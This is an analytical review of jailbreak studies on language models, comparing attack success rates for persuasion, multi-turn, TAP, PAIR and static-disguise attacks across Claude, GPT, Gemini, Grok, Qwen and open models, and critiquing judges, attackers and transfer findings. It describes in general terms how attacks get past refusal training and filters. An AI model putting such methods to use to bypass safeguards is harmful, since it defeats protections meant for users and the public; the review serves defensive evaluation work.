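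These coefficients describe a typical target, and Panfilov and colleagues left out the early Llama models, which didn't fit. The formula also can't account for Opus 4.7, a highly capable model that gave in to every attacker. What a developer trains a model to refuse matters separately from how capable it is. Results from Nogueira and colleagues' other targets support this. The older Qwen2.5-7B wrote 78% to 95% of the essays, depending on the attacker, while the even smaller Qwen3.5-4B wrote 13% to 48%.

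The formula implies that a model in service becomes easier to jailbreak over time, because its score is fixed while new attackers keep improving. A success rate measured last year is therefore probably too low today. Hagendorff and colleagues call this "alignment regression", meaning that each generation of models can weaken the safeguards of the one before. If new targets improve as fast as new attackers, the gap between them stays the same, so the general decline that the term suggests doesn't follow.

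### Did the targets refuse when asked directly?

Nogueira and colleagues state that these models refuse when a user simply asks for such an essay. Their argument depends on this, because persuasion can only override a refusal that would otherwise have happened, but they report no separate test of whether the models refuse the plain request.

The nearest thing to a test is the target's first reply, which comes before the attacker has any refusal to argue against. Opus wrote the essay in 17% of its first replies, compared with 6% across all three targets, so nearly all of these early essays came from Opus. About a third of the successful attacks on Opus needed no further persuasion after the first reply.

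Later turns added less than the paper's phrase "sustained pressure" suggests. The share of conversations with an essay rose from 6% to 22% by the second reply and 26% by the third, and the last two turns together added about 2 points. Most targets that gave in did so at the first follow-up. A plain second request might have caused some of that increase, but the researchers didn't test one.

The judge counted essays as successes even if they were written in the voice of a fictional character or had a disclaimer attached. In at least five of the ten conversations in which Opus persuaded itself to deny climate change, the target wrote the essay but refused to remove a note saying that it was one-sided. Counting these as successes is defensible, because someone who wants propaganda can delete the note. But the models complied only in part, and Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter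 judge would have lowered the success rates for creationism, flat earth and climate denial, the three topics that supplied most of the essays.

Qwen was both the judge and one of the models tested, which also looks like a weakness. In a companion study, Nogueira and colleagues had four models judge the same 300 conversations, and any two of them agreed 78% to 90% of the time. Those conversations had a different format, so this is only mildly reassuring. A bias towards its own answers could have made Qwen look a little more resistant than it was, but could hardly have produced a gap as large as the one between Opus and Grok.

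Each cell covers only ten runs, so its rate is very imprecise. Ten essays in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and no essays in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. The averages over 180 conversations are much more precise.

The most serious objection is that some of the essays the attackers requested may not warrant refusal. An essay defending creationism gives nobody a dangerous ability, and a student preparing for a debate might have a good reason to want one. Many people would call it over-refusal if a model declined. The essays on vaccines, race and the Holocaust are closer to what refusal training is meant to prevent, and the targets wrote only 22 of those in 270 conversations.

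### Most resistant in one study, least in the other

Claude 4 Sonnet was the hardest target in Hagendorff and colleagues' tests, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the easiest in Nogueira and colleagues'. The two models are about a year apart, so Anthropic's refusal training could have become weaker. The studies also used different attackers, but that can't explain the reversal. Even Grok, the weakest attacker, got essays from Opus in 30% of conversations, compared with 5% from Qwen and none from another copy of Grok.

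The kind of request is a better explanation. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, notes in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that leading models almost always refuse a direct request for help with a crime, but many readily complied when asked to persuade other people to commit it. A model that refuses to give instructions can evidently still write advocacy. Hagendorff and colleagues gave their top score only for usable instructions, whereas the judge in the other study accepted any one-sided essay.

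In FAR.AI's later tests, newer Claude and GPT models almost never complied with requests on extreme topics such as radicalisation. Opus 4.7's results partly fit this, since it wrote all 30 essays on creationism and none on the Holocaust. Its refusals seem to have depended on how much harm an essay would do. That can't fully explain the results, though, because on vaccines and race Opus wrote 16 essays in 60 conversations, while Grok wrote four and Qwen one.

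When Hagendorff and colleagues sent their 70 requests directly, Claude 4 Sonnet's answers had the third-highest average harm score of the nine targets, so it was not unusually strict about plain requests. It stood out in the longer conversations, where it refused in half of all its replies.

### How far the providers diverge under sustained conversation

TEMPEST is an attack program that runs several conversations about the same request in parallel, drops the ones that are going badly and extends the rest. Its inventors reported a success rate of 97% on GPT-4. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested it on ten newer models from eight vendors, with 100 harmful requests per model and DeepSeek V3.1 as the attacker.

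TEMPEST's success rate per request ranged from 42% to 100%, and was 96% or above for six of the ten models. Model size made no visible difference. TEMPEST succeeded on every request against both Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion. Its success rates were lower against OpenAI's two open models, at 73% and 78%, and it needed about 27 times as many queries against them as against Mistral Large 3. The method transfers across vendors, but the test included no Claude model and none of OpenAI's or Google's flagship products.

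Young's study is weaker evidence about the effect of conversation. Gemma 3 and Mistral Large 3 complied after an average of 1.1 and 1.0 turns, respectively, so the attacker rarely needed a second message. Young also did not send the plain requests for comparison, and some of these models might have answered them.

DeepSeek V3.1 was both a target and the main judge. A separate safety classifier agreed with its judgments on 79% of a sample of 500 conversations. Where they disagreed, DeepSeek alone labeled the conversation a jailbreak 74 times, and the classifier alone did so 32 times. A judge that overcounts jailbreaks inflates the success rate, by about 8 percentage points in this sample if the classifier was right. This bias weakens the findings, though Young calls it conservative and says it strengthens them.

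For the flagship products, the broadest comparison comes from Cisco, a vendor of security products with a commercial interest in showing that models need protection. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models with about 2,000 single prompts each and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. These are some of their results:

| Target | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
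|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34% | 88% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34% | 8% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look equally safe on single prompts. In conversation, GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro failed in most of the attacks. The five Claude models had similar failure rates, between 11% and 16%. The rates for OpenAI's models varied more. The two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 had rates of 12% and 13%, similar to the Claude models and much lower than GPT-5.4 itself. Knowing that a model is a GPT model is therefore not enough to predict whether an attack will work.

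The three providers ranked in the same order in PAIR's 2023 results and in Hagendorff and colleagues' grid, where Gemini 2.5 Flash was easier to break than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o was far easier than Claude 4 Sonnet. The same order across three different attack methods suggests lasting differences in how the companies train models to refuse dangerous requests. The order doesn't hold for every kind of request, as Opus 4.7's essays show. Grok's rank also varied between studies. Version 4.20 wrote the fewest essays in Nogueira and colleagues' study, while Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning was the easiest target in Cisco's.

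The increases from single prompts to conversation are less trustworthy than the order. Amazon's three Nova models all resisted attacks better in conversation than on single prompts, by 26 to 35 points. An attacker with extra turns should not do so much worse on the same task, so the two tests probably differ in more than length. Conley and Chang also counted each attack separately, with nearly five per conversation on average, instead of counting whole conversations. Attacks in the same conversation are not independent, so the published margins of error are too narrow.

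In Cisco's breakdown of five strategies, role-play had the highest success rate, at 30%, and gradual escalation the lowest, at 20%. The low rate for gradual escalation seems to conflict with the Wharton result, in which commitment had by far the largest effect. The results could both hold if commitment works mainly when the conversation already contains a full answer to a similar request. Wharton's scripted conversation included such an answer, but a real attacker would have to obtain it first.

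Turning on reasoning made one of the largest differences in Cisco's results, cutting the multi-turn attack success rate on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88% to 43%. Young found a similar drop between two versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from 97% for the standard version to 42% for the one that reasons at length. The Grok comparison is cleaner because the Kimi versions may also differ in training. The Wharton study made no such comparison. Neither attacker was trying to exploit the target's reasoning, and Young cites other work in which attackers did and refusals fell sharply.

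## Successive versions of a model under the same attacks

Old prompts can fail on a new version of a model just because the developer has trained against them. To compare two versions, researchers therefore have to run the same attack method again from the start on both, with the same attacker model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) came close to doing this with three Claude models, and the attacks succeeded most often against the newest.

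### Three Claude models and 7,826 requests

Nicola Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The requests fall into 55 subcategories, including malware, insults, copyright infringement and financial advice.

Franco tried persuasive rewriting, based on Zeng and colleagues' method, with one rewritten prompt per request. Another attack was TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), in which an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt and a scoring model rates the target's answers. The program then drops the weaker versions and writes variations on the better ones, here for up to three rounds and about two dozen prompts. Franco also tried static disguises, which are fixed changes to the request such as encoding it, splitting it up or putting it into a ready-made role-play.

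| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasive prompt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The first two rows give success rates per request. The last gives them per attempt, because each request went out in six disguises.

With nearly 8,000 requests, chance can't explain the differences in the persuasion row, but it could explain the small gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 under TAP. Fable 5 was clearly the most resistant of the three, and Fable 5.1 lost most or all of that advantage. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive prompt worked almost as well as TAP's tree search.

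The models also failed on different kinds of requests. With both attacks combined, Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical subjects such as phishing and ransomware (27%), and Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation (22%). Fable 5.1 complied on 46% of attempts in the psychological manipulation subcategory and 32% in white-collar crime.

Franco does not report how the models answered the same requests in plain wording. Models often help with some of these subjects, such as legal or financial advice, so part of each rate may not be due to the attack. The very low rates for static disguises suggest that this part is small, but a disguise can also stop a model from understanding a request that it would otherwise have answered.

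### Prompts that drew no reply

Fable 5 gave empty replies to 44% of the prompts. An empty reply can't be harmful, so Franco recalculated the rates using only the prompts that each model answered.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that drew a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, among those prompts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, among those prompts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

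The TAP rates are now fairly close, while the persuasion rates still differ by a factor of up to 14. Franco concludes that the three models resist search about equally well once they reply, but differ in how well they resist persuasive framing.

A weakness of the recalculation is that each model answered a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 left the most dangerous ones unanswered, the prompts it answered are not comparable with those Opus 4.8 answered.

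The cause of the empty replies is also uncertain. Franco treats them as the model declining to engage, but a model that declines normally writes a refusal, which counts as a reply here. Filters outside the model could have produced many of the empty replies. Anthropic released Fable 5 with additional safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and says elsewhere that it set them to block a wider margin of borderline requests than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that its safeguards block fewer harmless cybersecurity requests than Fable 5's. The change from 56% to 76% may therefore come partly from the filters rather than from refusal training. Filters could also explain why both Fable models had success rates of about 1% or less on cybersecurity, where Opus 4.8 had 9%.

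Empty replies can't account for the whole persuasion gap. Suppose Fable 5 had answered every persuasive prompt, and had complied with the ones it had left unanswered as often as Fable 5.1 complied with those it answered. The attack success rate against Fable 5 would have risen from 0.42% to about 4%, still well below 7.63%.

The contrast between framing and search is less clear than Franco's conclusion suggests, since TAP's attacker also relies on framing. About half of TAP's successes on both Fable models came in the first round, before the attacker had any answers to learn from. On Fable 5, these opening prompts worked for about 3% of requests, while the persuasive prompts worked for 0.42%. TAP has up to three opening prompts per request, but that alone would not produce a sevenfold difference. Fable 5 seems to have resisted the particular kind of appeal in the persuasive prompts better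 than it resisted the framings that TAP's attacker chose.

### The attacker changed as well

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a different attacker. The first round used a version of Qwen3-32B without refusals. The second used a similar version of Qwen3.8-27B because the first attacker was no longer the strongest available. A better attacker could have raised the attack success rates against Fable 5.1 even if Anthropic had changed nothing.

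Franco acknowledges this and gives three reasons to doubt that it explains the whole difference. One is that a stronger attacker should help every method about equally, but the gap is about sixteenfold for persuasion and, among answered prompts, "exactly zero" for TAP. The tables, however, show an eighteenfold gap for persuasion and TAP rates of 9.7% and 12.1%. More importantly, there is no reason to expect equal help, because a search such as TAP can recover from a badly written prompt, while a single-prompt attack depends entirely on the writing. In *HarmBench*, a weak rewriter made persuasion look almost useless.

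The second reason is that TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, and a stronger attacker should not lower the success rate. But persuasion's success rate on the same requests rose from 0.1% to 4.6%, so the combined rate hardly changed. Franco had also replaced the scoring model that steers TAP, which could have lowered the TAP figure.

Franco points out that the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family. This is only slightly reassuring, because when Nogueira and colleagues varied the attacker, three Qwen3.5 models of very different sizes did equally well, but a model from the previous Qwen generation did much worse.

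Panfilov and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how much the attacker could matter. If the target stayed the same, a rise in the attacker's academic test score from 50% to 59% would account for the entire difference under TAP, while the difference under persuasion would require a rise from 50% to 85%. They fitted the formula to attacks with up to 25 tries, so it may not hold for single prompts. Still, it suggests that the TAP result gives little evidence about whether Fable 5.1 is weaker, while the persuasion result probably reflects a real change in the model. Franco similarly trusts the direction of the change more than its size. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would show whether the attacker or the model caused the difference, but Franco has not done so.

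Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, so the comparison between them does not have this problem. It is good evidence that a new model can be considerably harder to break than an older one from the same company, even if filters account for some of the difference.

### Why Claude's zero in 2024 is not a baseline

Fable 5.1's 7.63%, compared with the 0% that Zeng and colleagues measured on two early Claude models, is weak evidence of a steep decline in resistance, because the two studies have little in common beyond the name of the attack.

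Zeng and colleagues used 50 explicit requests from AdvBench, while Franco's thousands of requests include many milder ones, which a model is more likely to give some help with. Zeng and colleagues' attack prompts were written by a version of GPT-3.5 trained on prompts that had worked on GPT-3.5. Franco's were written by Qwen models, which are several generations newer but were not trained on prompts that had worked on a rival's model. The judges also had different standards.

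The two studies may not have tested the same kind of persuasion. Franco lists role-play and hypotheticals among the persuasive strategies, but Zeng and colleagues' forty techniques do not include role-play. Early Claude models were much worse at resisting role-play than argument. Shah and colleagues got harmful text from Claude 2 in 61% of answers by giving it a persona. Using that figure as the baseline would suggest that Claude has become far more resistant since 2023, but that comparison would be no better than comparing Franco's results with Zeng and colleagues'.

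The number of attempts, however, favored the older attack, because Zeng and colleagues used up to 120 prompts per request and Franco used one. If the studies had been alike in every other way, this would make the older models' zero success rate stronger evidence that they resisted persuasion. To find out whether Claude has become easier to persuade, someone would have to run the same attack on old and current models.

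### How much the judge decides

Franco used a single model to score the answers during the attack, then had five models from different companies review only the apparent successes. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five agreed. The first column of the table is calculated from the share of apparent successes that passed this review.

| Target and attack | First judge alone | After the panel | Thrown out |
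|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, PAIR | 49% | 7.7% | 85% |
| Opus 4.8, TAP | 16% | 8.5% | 46% |
| Opus 4.8, persuasion | 5.4% | 3.0% | 45% |
| Fable 5, TAP | 8.4% | 5.0% | 40% |
| Fable 5, persuasion | 0.8% | 0.4% | 46% |
| Fable 5.1, TAP | 9.3% | 8.8% | 6% |
| Fable 5.1, persuasion | 10.6% | 7.6% | 28% |

With only the first judge, PAIR would have seemed to break Opus 4.8 on half of the requests and to be three times as effective as TAP. After the panel's review, it was slightly less effective than TAP. (PAIR covered only part of the request set, so even this comparison is rough.)

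The 6% for TAP on Fable 5.1 comes from the only run in which the attacker model was also the first judge. That model probably flagged only the clearest successes. The panel reviewed only what the first judge had flagged, so any jailbreaks it missed were not counted. Fable 5.1's true rate under TAP may therefore be higher than 8.75%, but the newer attacker may also have raised the measured rate. The size of either effect is unknown.

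The panel's members also disagreed with each other. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of the apparent successes and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20%. Franco checked how far this matters by counting the votes in every possible way. For TAP and persuasion combined, these are some of the results:

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
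| At least three | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least four | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All five | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 is the most resistant model under every rule. The order of the other two depends on the rule, with Opus 4.8 slightly worse when one or two votes are enough. The check helps answer the objection that lenient judges produced the ranking, but it can't correct for a different attacker or for successes the first judge missed.

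Franco also read some of Fable 5.1's answers to persuasive prompts that all five judges had confirmed as jailbreaks. About a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning, then gave the requested content anyway. In one, the model called the request emotional abuse, then listed the tactics as things to recognise. Franco thinks the panel was right to count these answers as jailbreaks. That is reasonable if the content would help an abuser, but a similar list could appear in a leaflet for victims. Psychological manipulation was Fable 5.1's worst subcategory, so counting these answers could noticeably raise its jailbreak rate.

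An experiment with human labels shows even larger differences between judges. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 330 answers that GPT-4o mini had given to jailbreak prompts, excluding those with standard refusal phrases. People labelled an answer a success if it showed an understanding of the harmful request and answered it completely. The researchers then applied judging methods from earlier studies to the same answers. The shares below are calculated from the reported accuracy figures.

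| Judging method | Answers counted as jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| *JailbreakRadar* | 92% |
| *HarmBench*, prompted model | 34% |
| Human labels | 22% |
| Souly and colleagues | 8% |
| A method built on Llama Guard | 0% |

Three of the four automated methods used GPT-4o mini as the judge, so the differences among those three come mainly from the instructions it was given. A newer judge is not reliably better. When Huang and colleagues ran Souly and colleagues' method with GPT-5.1 as the judge, it identified none of the successful attacks.

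Huang and colleagues' own judge first extracts the parts of an answer that bear on the original request, then decides whether they answer it in full. It agreed with the human labels 97% of the time. The comparison favours this judge because the labels follow the same definition of success, whereas Souly and colleagues were measuring how useful an answer would be. Even so, an attack success rate means very little without the name of the judge, and a change in the rate between two versions means little if the judge has changed too.

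### Published attacks on newer GPT and Llama models

Huang and colleagues also tested 11 published jailbreak methods on eight GPT and four Llama models, and scored the results with a smaller version of their judge. The methods include PAIR, handwritten prompts, requests disguised as code and conversations that escalate gradually. Success rates generally fell as the models got newer, most clearly within each family.

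This seems to conflict with Franco's results for Fable 5.1, but the two experiments measured different kinds of transfer. Huang and colleagues used Llama 2 or GPT-4o mini to generate their attack prompts and apparently sent the same prompts to all the targets, so even PAIR, which normally adapts to the model under attack, became a set of fixed prompts. Their experiment therefore measured whether prompts generated with older models work on newer ones. Franco measured whether the attack method transfers, since the attacker wrote new prompts and TAP could adapt them to each target.

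The experiments agree where they overlap. Franco's static disguises, which are also old, published tricks, hardly worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. One would expect both results if developers train new models on known attacks. Neither result shows whether that training also protects against attacks the developer hasn't seen.

The time spans also differ. A trend can be downward over a dozen models even if one release is worse than the one before it. Huang and colleagues didn't test any Claude models, so their trend may not apply to Anthropic's models.

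Their definition of success probably makes the decline look steeper, because an answer has to be complete to count and newer models often give partial answers. A partial answer can be an improvement in safety, but it is different from a refusal. Huang and colleagues also found that attacks on small models sometimes failed because the models could not follow the complicated instructions.

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much less effective known prompts can become between versions. It reports results for two 2023 versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all long since replaced.

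| Attack | GPT-3.5, June | GPT-3.5, November | GPT-4, June | GPT-4 Turbo, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 22.2% | 33.8% | 20.9% | 9.7% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 24.7% | 3.1% | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| Persuasive prompts | 15.2% | 11.3% | 17.0% | 11.6% |
| A variant of TAP | 63.0% | 47.6% | 55.8% | 57.7% |

The newer GPT-3.5 complied with plain requests more often than the older one, but handwritten jailbreaks almost stopped working on it. General caution can't explain that combination, so OpenAI had probably trained the model to recognise jailbreaks that were circulating online. Prompts from the TAP variant worked less well on the newer GPT-3.5 but as well as ever on GPT-4 Turbo, which would have seemed nearly immune if tested only with the handwritten jailbreaks.

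### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's tests give Franco's main finding some independent support. Anthropic sent its models plainly harmful requests in seven languages and measured how often the answers helped with the harm. Through the API, without operator instructions, the rate was 5.3% for Fable 5.1 and 3.1% for Fable 5. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and another recent model, Opus 5, came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details, much as Franco observed.

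Anthropic adds that its reviewers found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying models as Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, but with fewer safeguards.

If Fable 5.1 is more forthcoming even when nobody tries to persuade it, as these results suggest, part of the increase from 0.42% to 7.63% in Franco's numbers may be a general loosening. The size of that part is unknown because the two test sets are too different to subtract one rate from the other. A wish to reduce over-refusal can't explain why Anthropic would accept such a change, because Fable 5 already refused only 0.01% of harmless test requests through the API.

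On Anthropic's consumer website, where the model also receives safety instructions, the difference between the versions disappears, and both gave harmless answers to about 99.5% of the harmful requests. Cybersecurity tests of the complete system were also reassuring. Fable 5.1 resisted one automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did, even though the attacker could make up to 400 calls and go back to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. Franco's result therefore mainly concerns people who use the model through the API, and subjects that the filters don't cover. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1.

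OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra had a 91.5% refusal rate on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls Astra its most robust frontier model to date.

The choice of prompts can exaggerate improvements of this kind. For one set of tests, OpenAI used fixed prompts that attacker models had written to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI points out that the earlier models were bound to do badly on these prompts. A new version could score better than they did simply because it has different weaknesses. OpenAI also took half of the prompts from an attacker that it did not use in training, which partly guards against a good score from a model that has merely learned its training examples.

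Its second test is more convincing because it uses adaptive attackers, which converse with the model and change their approach in response to its answers. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training too, and describes them as quite different from those it trained on. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of n attempts, and Astra did better than its predecessors. The test comes close to measuring method transfer between versions, but OpenAI chose the attackers and the judge, and nobody outside the company has repeated it with the same attackers.

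A later GPT release shows that a new version can lose such gains. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused requests in one biology test when OpenAI had switched off the external classifiers. GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with all the production safeguards had always refused.

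The requests in that test were not persuasion attacks, but the episode shows that a point release may not keep its predecessor's refusals. The repaired version's perfect score on the same test doesn't show whether it would refuse different requests of the same kind.

### Direct requests for harmful persuasion

For Gemini, the clearest comparison between versions involves no jailbreak. FAR.AI asked models to persuade a user of something harmful, such as joining a terrorist group, and counted how often they tried. In August 2025, every model it tested tried in at least about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from February 2026, repeats the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried in fewer than 10% of these cases, while Gemini 3 Pro tried in almost all of them, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

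The test's instructions described the task as research and urged the model to be as persuasive as possible. FAR.AI removed both statements, which had some effect, but Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time. An attack success rate for Gemini 3 Pro on these topics would therefore provide very little evidence about persuasion attacks, since there were few refusals to overcome.

According to FAR.AI, Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also found the model more inclined to manipulate than earlier versions. Google saw no evidence that it was more effective at manipulation, but FAR.AI considers the test too small to rule that out.

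Gemini's compliance did not follow a steady trend. It rose and fell across successive releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash complied less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini 2.0 Flash had complied nearly every time. Gemini 3 Pro complied in about 90% of the clearly harmful cases at the low reasoning setting and about 25% at the high one, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both. The difference between Gemini 3 Pro's two settings was larger than the average change from one Claude version to the next in Franco's tests.

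## A study of twenty open models: why jailbreaks carry over

Any two models may differ in training data, size and refusal training all at once, so testing a few pairs reveals little about why jailbreaks transfer between some models and not others. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compares every pair among 20 open models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Jailbreaks transferred most reliably between models that represent harmless text in similar ways.

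The study was later published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026). The new title presents similarity as the cause of transfer, while the earlier one presented it only as a predictor. The evidence that similarity predicts transfer is reasonably good, but the evidence that it causes transfer is weaker. The study also didn't vary refusal training, which probably matters more than either title suggests.

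### Two million answers

The 20 models are seven Llama models from Meta, seven Gemma models from Google and six Qwen models from Alibaba. They range from half a billion to 70 billion parameters, and newer models have since replaced them.

The prompts came from Souly and colleagues' collection, which applies 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 prompts. The strategies include five of Zeng and colleagues' persuasion techniques, rewrites by PAIR, personas, ciphers and GCG suffixes. Every model received the same prompts, so the study measures prompt transfer.

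Each model answered each prompt ten times, which makes about two million answers in all. GPT-4o mini, using Souly and colleagues' method, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the original request. Angell and colleagues then calculated two numbers from the ten scores s₁ to s₁₀:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the highest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

Strength and success often differ. A prompt that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both 0 and 1, so a single answer would have been a poor measure of the prompt.

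The researchers predicted transfer from a prompt's strength on the first model, the source, and its success on the second, the target. They counted a prompt as working on the target if its success was at least 0.5, a lenient standard because one bad answer in ten is enough.

### Comparing models by their neighbours

When a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Two models' lists can have different lengths, and the same position can mean different things in each, so comparing them number by number is useless. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts have similar representations within each model.

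Suppose there are four harmless prompts, and each model has one nearest neighbour for each of them:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe for bread | Recipe for soup | Recipe for soup |
| Recipe for soup | Recipe for bread | Recipe for bread |
| Poem about bread | Poem about soup | Recipe for bread |
| Poem about soup | Poem about bread | Poem about bread |

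Model A groups the prompts by the kind of text requested, while model B puts the poem about bread next to the bread recipe. The models have five distinct links between them and share three, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

The study used 10,000 harmless prompts and the 100 nearest neighbours of each. A similarity of 0.28 means two models' lists for a prompt share about 44 of 100 neighbours on average, compared with about one for random lists. Angell and colleagues rarely saw similarities above 0.5, which corresponds to about 67 shared neighbours.

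The study used representations from a layer four fifths of the way through each model because that depth predicted transfer best. This choice probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

### What the transfer score measures

For each pair of models, the researchers calculated an AUROC score. This is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target had greater strength on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success on the target no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that every prompt that worked had greater strength on the source than every prompt that failed.

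The AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it works on the target, not how often prompts succeed. If only ten of 1,000 prompts work on the target, but they are the ten strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1 even though the target resisted 99% of the prompts. If 900 work and their strength on the source is unrelated, the AUROC is 0.5. With a high AUROC, an attacker could use strength on the source to decide which prompts to try first, but could not infer from the score how many would work.

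Some of the agreement between models may have little to do with shared weaknesses. A cipher that neither model can decode will fail on both, and a mild request will often succeed on both. Cipher results should match more often between models of similar ability, and those models may also represent text more similarly. Angell and colleagues don't report a test that separates the effect of ability from the effect of similar representations.

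They also averaged the scores for the two directions of each pair, because their similarity measure is the same both ways. Averaging reduces the 380 ordered pairs to 190 values and removes any difference between the two directions. That difference could be large, since *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of jailbreak research, suggests that prompts transfer well when the source model is more capable or more safety-aware than the target.

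### Similar pairs and dissimilar pairs

No highly similar pair had a low transfer score. Some dissimilar pairs had high scores too, so strong transfer does not require similarity.

In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose and acknowledged that similarity might be a proxy for another factor. Model family is an obvious candidate, since models from the same family tended to be more similar. Angell noted that such models may share training data or have learned from one another. Of the 190 pairs, 57 are within a family, and these may account for most of the highly similar pairs.

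The fit was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that the relationship strengthens with scale. However, only six models are that large. They form 15 pairs, four of them within a family, so a few pairs could explain the trend.

A listener at the talk raised a more serious objection. A model should represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet refuse very differently. Angell replied that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so a correlation found with them is more impressive. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but it doesn't answer the objection, and Angell accepted that someone could construct such a counterexample.

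Vicuna and Llama 2 share their pretraining, but only one of PAIR's 88 Vicuna prompts worked on Llama 2. Neither model is in Angell and colleagues' set, so their similarity is unknown. Even if it is high, the PAIR result need not contradict Angell and colleagues' study, because AUROC depends on how the prompts are ranked, not on how many succeed. As with Cialdini's principles on the same two models, similarity may help determine which prompts work best, while refusal training may help determine how many work at all. The study can't measure how much safety training matters, because all 20 of its models had received it.

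### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by making models more similar. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained the smaller model (the student) to imitate the larger one (the teacher) on harmless requests. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 2 27B, and by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student had higher average success on the teacher in all three pairs.

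Transfer increased in the first test because the set of prompts that counted as strong on the student changed. The prompts and the teacher stayed the same throughout, so no prompt became better at breaking the teacher. Angell gave an example in the talk. One famous persona prompt worked very well on Qwen 2.5 7B, while its teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, refused it. After the imitation training, the student began to refuse it too. When a prompt like that drops out of the strong group, the group's average success on the teacher goes up. The increase shows only that the student became a better predictor of which prompts work on the teacher.

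A second test largely avoids this problem. GCG suffixes optimised on the trained student transferred better than those optimised on the original model. The gain was slight for the smallest pair and, by Angell's account, roughly 50% or more for the larger ones.

Neither test isolates the effect of similarity, because the student learned from text that the teacher had written. The two models therefore also shared training data, and perhaps a style of answering. A student trained to imitate an unrelated third model would have been a useful control. Transfer also did not track similarity perfectly during training, since similarity jumped early and then levelled off. Angell and colleagues think this mismatch may be because they measured similarity at a single layer.

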